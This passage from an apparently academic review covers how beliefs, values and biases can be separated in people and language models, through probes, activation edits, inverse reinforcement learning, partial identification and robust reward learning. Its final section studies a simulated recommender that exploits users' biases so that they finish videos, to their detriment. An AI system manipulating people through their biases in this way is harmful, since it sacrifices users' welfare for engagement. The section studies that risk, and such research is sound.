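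This is good evidence that moral content interferes with the other ratings, but it doesn't show that the model stores its moral judgements in the moral direction. Suppose a grammar rating equals g + 0.5m, where g is the sentence's grammar and m is its morality. If all of m's influence came through the moral direction, removing that direction would leave g, while reversing it would give g − 0.5m, which is no more accurate than the original rating. But if half of m's influence came through another route, removing the direction would leave g + 0.25m, and reversing it would leave exactly g. Cho and colleagues suggest that the models may represent morality redundantly, which would fit this explanation, though they aren't certain why simply removing the direction failed.

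### Beliefs, values and moves in a maze

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried more directly to separate an agent's beliefs from its values in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated a text maze. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze, wrote out its reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The data cover 200 runs and 3,194 moves.

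The researchers estimated beliefs with probes that read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together, the probes give a probability for each of the maze's 142 possible states. To estimate values, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the value of a state, g(s), is a weighted sum of the activations for that state. They also assumed that the model chooses moves by the softmax rule, with β set to 1 and each move worth the g of the state it leads to. They then looked for the weights that made the model's actual moves most probable.

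The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model loses by not making the best move, given its estimated beliefs:

gap = maxₐ′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)],

where a is the move it made and a′ ranges over all four moves. Suppose the probes put an 80% chance on the model being in cell A and 20% on cell B. Moving right would lead to a state worth 2 from A but 0 from B, while moving up would lead to a state worth 1 from either. Moving right is worth 1.6 on average and moving up is worth 1, so if the model moves up, the gap is 0.6.

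Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they forced it to make straight away.

| Measure | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Probes identify the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probes identify whether the model has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Value estimate predicts the model's move | 29.2% | 45.2% |

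The accuracy figures come from states that the researchers kept out of the probes' training, and on those states the gap fell from 0.316 to 0.199. Reasoning therefore made the moves more consistent with the estimated beliefs and values, although the probes estimated the model's position less accurately afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the improvement didn't come from a more accurate estimate of the state. Another possibility is that the activations at the end of the reasoning mostly encode the decision, while the model can still get information about the maze from the prompt.

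The value estimate, g, is the weakest part of the study. Guessing among four moves would be right 25% of the time, so its accuracy of 29.2% is barely better than chance. If g is wrong, a move that fits the model's real preferences will count as a mismatch. In a separate four-room maze test, the researchers fitted the same kind of estimate to the best possible moves instead of the model's own, and accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations therefore contain a good ranking of states for the task, but the model's moves don't follow it closely.

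The split between values and mistakes also depends on the assumed choice rule. As in the umbrella example, the moves determine only the product of β and g, so halving β would double both the values and the gap. Okcu and colleagues repeated the analysis with several settings of β and found that the gap always fell after reasoning. But this check could hardly have failed, because using the same new β in both conditions rescales both gaps by the same factor. A stricter test would let β differ between the conditions, since reasoning may make choices more reliable. The fall would disappear only if β were about 1.7 times as high without reasoning as after it. That seems unlikely, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

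Even a perfect estimate of g would not isolate the model's intrinsic values, because g also includes expectations about the future. A cell next to the key is valuable because it leads to the key, just as the reward for walking to the café can include the value of the coffee.

The study also tested what changes the model's decisions. The researchers repeatedly forced the model to choose a move during its reasoning and asked it six questions about the state of the maze. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but one of its six answers switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly answered that the wall was there.

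Editing the activations had little effect. A readout of the activations at the last 12 tokens (words or parts of words) of the reasoning could predict fairly well how decisive the model was. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases. Changing the text had a much larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or more. They caution that other edits to the activations might have worked.

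Edits have worked better in other settings. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked for the capital. They measured the strength of each possible answer by inserting activations from the model's reasoning into a neutral prompt and checking whether the resulting text mentioned that answer. Amplifying the representation of one answer made the models choose it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

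Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these representations beliefs, meaning whatever guides the answer, whether or not the model treats it as true. Their measure is the share of layers and steps that mention the true answer minus the share that mention the false one. In Gemma 3 27B, it fell from −0.22 to −0.40 when the false statement came from Encyclopaedia Britannica instead of an anonymous Reddit post, which looks like a response to evidence. It also fell from −0.01 to −0.49 when the instruction changed from trusting the model's own knowledge to treating the user as authoritative. That instruction might serve as evidence about who is right, but it might equally set a new goal. The measure therefore can't distinguish representing New York as the true answer from aiming to give it as the answer.

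### Changing the stakes without changing the evidence

Researchers can come closer to changing only the values with a language model than with a person, because they can give the model the same evidence repeatedly with different stakes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models and 500 cases of each of three kinds of uncertain fact: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

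For every case, they asked each model 16 questions. Three asked how likely the fact was, one asked for a decision without stating the stakes, and the other 12 asked for decisions with stated stakes. For example, one offered a bet that gains r points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. If z is the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, the bet is worth

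rz − (1 − z) = (r + 1)z − 1.

This is the umbrella formula qv − c, with z as the belief q, r + 1 as the value v and 1 as the cost c. Changing r therefore changes the value while the evidence about the patient stays the same. The last column shows the best choice for a model whose belief is 15%.

| Gain r | Value v | Worth taking if the belief is above | Best choice at a belief of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
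| 2 | 3 | 33.3% | Decline |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | Decline |
| 9 | 10 | 10% | Accept |
| 19 | 20 | 5% | Accept |

A consistent model that accepts only the last two bets must have a belief between 10% and 20%. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same stakes either by telling the model to act if the probability was above a given level or by stating that one kind of error was r times as bad as the other.

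They then asked whether a single number z per case could account for all 16 answers. This question is trivial unless we restrict how beliefs turn into actions. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions have 8,192 possible patterns of answers, so we could divide the numbers between 0 and 1 into 8,192 intervals and assign one pattern to each. A single number would then reproduce any behaviour, however inconsistent, but nobody could interpret it as a belief. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that, for each decision,

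log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z, where b is positive.

The numbers a and b can differ between questions but not between cases. Because b must be positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely, which rules out a mirror image just as assuming β > 0 did. The further assumption that a model's stated probability equals z on average fixes the scale of z.

With these restrictions, one number predicted the answers of the most capable models well. When the researchers estimated z from one group of questions and used it to predict the answers to another, they ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The formula also predicted answers for kinds of decisions and subject matter that they hadn't used to fit it. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of the other answers combined. Less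 capable models were less predictable, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent rule.

This is strong evidence that a capable model's answers reflect something like a belief when the stakes are known. But the researchers' instructions supplied the values in the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the model has preferences of its own, or what they are. Allowing a second hidden number didn't improve the predictions, perhaps because the prompt had already supplied the values.

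When a model doesn't follow its instructions, different combinations of beliefs and values can again explain the same behavior. Suppose a model is told to act when the probability is above 20%, but acts only when its stated probability is above 30%. It may be more reluctant to act than the instruction allows, or it may follow the instruction exactly but overstate its probabilities. The formula treats the stated probabilities as correct on average, so it attributes the difference to the decision rule.

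Beliefs may also change between questions even when the evidence stays the same, because the models reason afresh each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder generated several openings to the reasoning about each case, then collected several stated probabilities from each opening. Differences between the openings accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. A researcher who looks for a belief in the activations therefore needs to compare it with decisions from the same run. Smolin and Wilder examined only outputs, so they did not test whether any component of a model stores z.

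### Predicting people's choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of the open language model Llama 3.1 70B trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The data contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, written out as text. The experiments include gambles, memory tests and games in which people learn which options pay best. Centaur predicts a person's next choice from the instructions and their earlier choices.

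Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models in all but one of the experiments Binz and colleagues compared. It gave people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the psychological models and 56% for Llama before the extra training. It also did better than the psychological models when the researchers changed a familiar game's story from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a game with two. And it predicted answers to logic problems, a kind of task missing from its training, better than Llama did.

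In one game used to study how people decide, a person's first choice affects which options they get next. Some people repeat choices that paid off, while others plan using what they know about how the game works. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play, some runs showed one of these strategies, some showed the other, and some showed a mixture. They also predicted the brain activity of people playing this game better from Centaur's activations than from Llama's. None of these tests looked for separate representations of values and beliefs, and Binz and colleagues left closer study of Centaur's internal workings to future research.

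Critics argue that accurate prediction is weak evidence about the process behind a choice. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested the model on four tasks where it had done especially well. It still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four when the instructions were removed or replaced by an order to always answer "J". When everything was removed except the sequence of choices, it still did better on two. Its advantage there can't depend on what the options were or what rewards they gave. It may have used simpler patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any of these conditions, so it does use the context to some extent.

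Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, and they call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer a human-like mechanism from human-like output. They gave five other language models a description of the planning game but no training on human choices. Some of these models predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur. The comparison is rough, because they had to estimate probabilities by repeating each question 150 times at a setting where answers vary little. They also found that models without training on human choices could match brain activity well, which weakens the case that Centaur's brain results reveal a shared mechanism.

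Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) also object, in *Not Even Wrong*, that Centaur's design rules out too little. A theory of memory rules out some results, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict even those if they appeared in its training data. They therefore describe Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Smolin and Wilder restrict how beliefs turn into actions for a similar reason, because a scheme that can fit any behaviour can't show which process produced it. Other tests suggest that Centaur's capabilities also differ from people's. Bowers and colleagues found considerable differences in short-term memory and reaction times, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

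Centaur can still help researchers find an interpretable account of people's choices. Binz and colleagues used it to study an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the formula's score improved from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

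The new formula has separate numbers for the weight people give each expert and for how consistently they choose. Centaur helped to find the formula, but the study does not show that Centaur itself contains the same separate parts. The expert weights could also reflect beliefs about which experts are reliable, or a preference for products that a particular expert likes.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) looks for tendencies that a person carries from one task to another. It trains a language model to predict what someone will do in one task from a record of what they did in a different one. The tasks include gambles, choices between earlier and later rewards, and offers to share money. Prediction errors were lower with the original records than with shuffled ones, though the difference was small in some comparisons (0.790 against 0.858, and 0.780 against 0.786). Something about the person therefore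 carries over, but it could be their values, their patience or how carefully they answer.

### What reading, editing and counterfactual tests support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that there are three kinds of evidence for a claim about what a network component holds, and that each supports a different conclusion. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. The table applies their distinctions to a component that might hold v, the value a person places on staying dry.

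| Test | Question | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Can a probe predict v from the component? | The component contains information about v in these data | Whether the network uses it |
| Editing | Does changing the component change the predicted choices? | The component affects predictions, on average, for the prompts tested | Whether it holds only v, and whether other components do the same job |
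| Counterfactual | For this person on this morning, would the prediction have been different if only v had been different? | A claim about this prediction | Whether the same is true of other people and mornings |

By this standard, the readout of decisiveness in the maze shows only that the information was present. Reversing the moral direction shows that the direction affects ratings of price, but not that it is the model's only representation of morality. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A direction that reliably makes a model more polite can be used to control politeness, but it may also change other things, and many other directions might work as well.

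To get counterfactual evidence about a network, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one component changed, which nobody can do with a person's decision. But the researcher still has to decide what should stay fixed. If changing the supposed value component also alters the activations the network uses to calculate the chance of rain, the result doesn't show the effect of the value alone. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when such edits answer a counterfactual question.

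They also examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers on the internal workings of models. About half used words that could suggest a stronger conclusion than the evidence supported, such as stating that a component "encodes" a concept when the evidence showed only that a probe could read the concept from it. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

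Some researchers consider a method good enough if it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks, whether or not it finds the true components. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there and fail elsewhere. For example, the probe in the rainy town worked only until people's beliefs changed.

Researchers can learn more from an edit if they also vary the belief and the value. Suppose β = 1, c = 1, and an edit raises the log-odds of taking the umbrella by 0.5 for someone with q = 0.5 and v = 4. The edited component might hold v, q, their product or β. If the network follows the umbrella formula and the edit changes nothing else, the edit's effect on predictions for people with a different q or v will depend on which of these the component holds.

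| What the component holds | Effect at q = 0.5, v = 4 | Effect at q = 0.75, v = 4 | Effect at q = 0.5, v = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value v | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |
| The belief q | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| The product qv | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| The rationality parameter β | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

The pattern across all three cases can distinguish the four, but a single edit on an ordinary morning can't. Like the umbrella experiment, the test is limited because it depends on the formula and can't rule out the mirror image. It also requires a researcher to change the stakes and the evidence separately while editing the network. Smolin and Wilder changed the stakes but didn't look at activations, and Okcu and colleagues edited activations in a maze where the goal never changed.

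## What can be done when the separation is only partial?

A model doesn't have to separate values from beliefs and capabilities to predict what someone will do tomorrow if nothing changes. The separation matters when circumstances change, or when somebody acts on the person's behalf. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a simulated four-legged "ant" that learned to walk from demonstrations. One method learned a reward that also absorbed how the ant's body responded to its actions, and the ant failed completely when the researchers disabled two of its legs. Another method wrote the learned quantity as

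g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

and kept only g as the reward. The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the value of where an action leads. With g as its reward, the ant developed a new way of crawling. The proof that g is the true reward, up to a constant, requires actions to have certain results and rewards to depend only on the state.

### Conclusions that every explanation shares

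When more than one explanation fits the data, a researcher can keep them all and look for conclusions that hold under every one. Economists call this partial identification. These conclusions are correct as long as the true explanation is among those kept.

The four people who walk to the café 68% of the time show how this works. Suppose the café introduces a charge that costs a visitor 2 units, or that it gets worse and a visit is worth half as much as before.

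| Reading | Now | New charge of 2 units | Visit worth half as much | Path closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coffee | 68% | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| Enjoys the walk | 68% | 50% | 68% | 73% |
| Doubts the café is open | 68% | 58% | 49% | 27% |
| Impatient | 68% | 58% | 49% | 27% |

The first two people differ only in their rewards. They respond identically to the charge because it takes 2 units from both. The worse café affects them differently, since halving its reward takes 2 units from the person who gets 4 from it and nothing from the person who gets 0. A researcher who couldn't tell these two people apart could still predict the effect of the charge exactly.

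The other two people respond less to the charge, because one expects to pay it only half the time and the other gives less weight to the future. If these four were the only candidates, the researcher could still conclude that the charge would reduce walking to between 50% and 58%.

### Fixed predictions from unknown rewards

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a general test for which predictions are fixed. The test requires that the researcher know the discount factor and that people's beliefs match the transition probabilities in the data. This leaves only the rewards unknown, so the test covers the first two rows of the table but not the last two.

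With A actions and X states there are AX rewards, but behaviour supplies only (A − 1)X numbers, which leaves X rewards free. A prediction is fixed if it stays the same whatever values these take. To check this, let r_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, and let J be any action chosen as a reference. The observed behaviour implies that

r_a = M_a r_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)⁻¹.

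Here F_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, I is the identity matrix, and the researcher can calculate b_a from the data. Suppose a change in circumstances multiplies r_a by a matrix H_a and adds known amounts, and let M̃_a be M_a recalculated with the new transitions. If the discount factor stays the same, the new behaviour is fixed exactly when

H_a M_a = M̃_a H_J for every action a other than J.

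The added amounts don't appear in this condition. A charge or subsidy of a known size leaves every H equal to I and every M unchanged, so the condition always holds. Closing the path changes only M̃, so the condition fails. Halving the value of a café visit changes H in only one state, and the condition fails because walking links that state to the other.

Removing an option also gives a fixed prediction, unless it removes some states too. Changing rewards by a percentage generally doesn't, and neither does giving one group another group's rewards. Assuming a particular formula for the rewards can fix more predictions, but only if the formula is right. A fixed prediction of behaviour doesn't guarantee a fixed prediction of welfare, which is what an assistant or a government usually cares about.

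Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested these ideas on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Data on land prices contradicted this, so the researchers built a second model without the assumption. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, as the theory implies they must. The theory doesn't guarantee agreement about the response to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a fertiliser tax, and the models' predictions for this differed, sometimes in direction.

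Rawat and Rust cite van der Laan and colleagues (2026) as also showing that some predictions are fixed even when the model as a whole is not. The same work gives another way to determine the rewards themselves, by knowing a policy whose average reward is zero in every state.

### Ranges instead of single answers

Even when the observed choices don't determine a prediction, a researcher can work out its possible range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) search through all the rewards that fit the observed choices and a few mild assumptions, such as that entering a market costs something. The largest and smallest outcomes that these rewards predict are the ends of the range.

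They applied the method to a 2007 study of export subsidies, which assumed, among other things, that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting. The study found that subsidising export revenues gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. This ranking still holds under weaker assumptions, but only if firms recover the same amount in all circumstances. If the amount can vary, subsidies for starting to export might do better than the others. The method therefore shows which assumption needs checking, though not which subsidy is best.

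### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the opposite case, in which an observer knows what an AI system is trying to achieve but not what it believes about cause and effect. They make three main assumptions:

- The system has a world model, meaning a set of cause-and-effect rules, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
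- The observer sees the system's situations, its decisions and the resulting utility.
- The system is "grounded", which means that it is right about the probable results of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it.

A grounded system can still be wrong about other environments. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows that 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and that among these patients A always works and B works half the time. It must now treat people who take another drug that sets their blood pressure to that level.

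The other 60% of patients have never been at that level, so the data don't show how either treatment would work for them there. The system might believe that A would work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. In general, if z is the new blood pressure level, the smallest advantage that A could have in the system's world model is

P_A(z and success) − [P_B(z and success) + 1 − P_B(z)].

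The smallest possible advantage of A is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, and the smallest possible advantage of B is −0.8. Since neither number is positive, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that no other analysis of the same data could rule one out, because A is better under one world model that fits the data and B is better under another.

The bound is more useful when the new conditions have already been observed more often. If a share s of patients already had that blood pressure and the treatments worked equally often among them, the smallest advantage of A would be 1.5s − 1, so the observer could rule out B once s passed two thirds. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range.

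Weaker assumptions widen it:

| What the observer can assume | Smallest advantage of A | Smallest advantage of B |
|---|---|---|
| The system is grounded and pursues the recorded utility | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Its probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| By its own goal, at least 90% of recorded successes are successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how its own goal relates to recorded successes | −1 | −1 |
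| Something affecting blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |

The last two rows are uninformative, because −1 is the worst possible result on this scale. Bellot and colleagues prove that an unspecified change always leads to this result, whatever the system has done before. They also prove that we can never tell from behaviour whether a system believes its decisions are fair, because any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness. Fairness here means that a person would have done equally well as a member of another group.

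These bounds are hard to apply to people. An observer rarely knows a person's goal, and the fourth row shows what happens without that knowledge. The tennis players' goal was known, but their serving strategies were flawed, so either they misjudged their chances, and thus weren't grounded, or they didn't choose the best option given their beliefs.

### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

An assistant may have to act before anyone can narrow the set of explanations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option x that minimises

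max L(r, x) over every reward function r that fits the data,

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. For an assistant planning on someone's behalf, the loss is its regret. The value of this minimum shows how badly the best choice could turn out, so it also shows whether the data are good enough for the task.

In one simulation, a person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left, based on the objects each passes on a three-lane road. The true answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, such as comparisons between routes, the rewards that still fit give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by up to 1.64. Because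 the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which driver Alice prefers.

If the task is to estimate the reward itself, the robust estimate, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case error, may be inconsistent with the data. For example, if only v = 4 and v = 8 fit someone's behaviour, the robust estimate is 6, which is wrong by 2 in either case.

The framework covers planning, but Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another. The umbrella example shows what an assistant could lose by being cautious when it has to act. Suppose the real chance of rain is 17.5%, and the assistant knows that its owner is either the baseline person, the person who doubts the rain, or the erratic chooser. If each of them loses 1 unit by carrying the umbrella, packing it is worth 0.175v − 1.

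| Person | Value of packing if carrying costs 1 | Value of packing if staying dry is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.30 | −0.075 |
| Doubts the rain | +0.40 | +0.050 |
| Erratic chooser | +0.05 | +0.008 |

In the first column, packing the umbrella risks a loss of 0.3 and leaving it risks a loss of 0.4, so the robust choice is to pack it. This holds even if nine in ten owners are like the baseline person, who would be better off without the umbrella. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that nobody knows how likely each reward function is. An assistant that has good evidence about those likelihoods would waste it by using the worst case.

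The second column describes the same three people in different units, and the robust choice changes to leaving the umbrella behind. Changing the unit is harmless when we describe one person's preferences, but here the method compares one candidate's loss with another's, and behaviour doesn't provide a common scale. Lazzati and Metelli limit all rewards to the range from 0 to 1, which is also a choice of scale.

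Robust choice also works only if the starting set of reward functions is reasonably small. If the set contains the reverse of every reward function, the half-maximal regret bound applies, and the assistant can do no better than if it had observed nothing.

### Learning people's biases first

When values are hard to isolate, one option is to learn people's biases first and then work out their values from their behaviour. The umbrella experiment did something similar, since the heavier umbrella revealed β before anything was known about v. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that this order is dangerous. A system that has learned only people's biases can exploit those biases and give nothing in return, whereas one that has learned only what people want has to offer them some of it to influence them.

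Their model is a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe what a user enjoys, such as certain genres, and five more describe which tricks work on them, such as cliffhangers. Each video has ten matching numbers. If D is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and T is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses, then

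chance of watching to the end = exp(−D² − T²) and value to the user = 10 − 100D².

Doing something else is worth 0, so a video benefits the user only if D² is below 0.1. Gorman and Armstrong simulated 150 users and five systems. Four chose videos to maximise the number that users finished. One of these had complete information about each user from the start, and the other three learned from what users watched. The fifth always chose the video that the user would enjoy most.

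| System | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with no knowledge | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative |
| Starts with the user's preferences | Between the systems above and below | Negative, but the least harmful of the four |
| Knows both preferences and biases | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Chooses what the user would enjoy most | About 46% | About +3 |

Users finished as many videos with the system that started with only their biases as with the one that started with only their preferences, because D and T play the same role in the formula. But the system that started with biases harmed users more, especially at first. As each system learned what it was missing, its recommendations approached those of the system that had full information.

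This supports the claim that learning biases first is worse, at least for a while. But the system that knew everything, including users' values, still harmed them because its goal was to get videos finished. The largest difference in the model, between −2.4 and +3, comes from the goal. Whether users lose overall also depends on Gorman and Armstrong's choice of 10 in the formula. If it were 15, the system that knew everything would leave users better off on average, though still worse off than with the videos they would enjoy most.

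Some evidence supports the concern. Gorman and Armstrong cite a field experiment in which people sometimes clicked more because they couldn't find what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would encourage this.

Robust choice would prevent the harm in this model if the system's goal were to benefit the user. Suppose such a system has information about a user's biases but none about their preferences. For any video it could recommend, some possible user has a D² of at least 1.25, which makes the video worth −115 or less to them. If the system recommends nothing, the user loses at most the 10 units that a perfect video is worth, so recommending nothing is the robust choice. The user then misses out on videos worth about 3 units a day, and the system gets no viewing data, so it can't learn their preferences unless it prompts them to state them.

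None of this restrains a system whose goal is to get people to finish videos. Such a system can predict what people will watch without knowing which of its ten numbers represent people's values and which represent their biases, so uncertainty about those values gives it no reason for caution. Its owner could also take what a cautious assistant had learned about people's biases and use it to get people to finish videos. This would be easier if the assistant's network stored those biases in a separate block.
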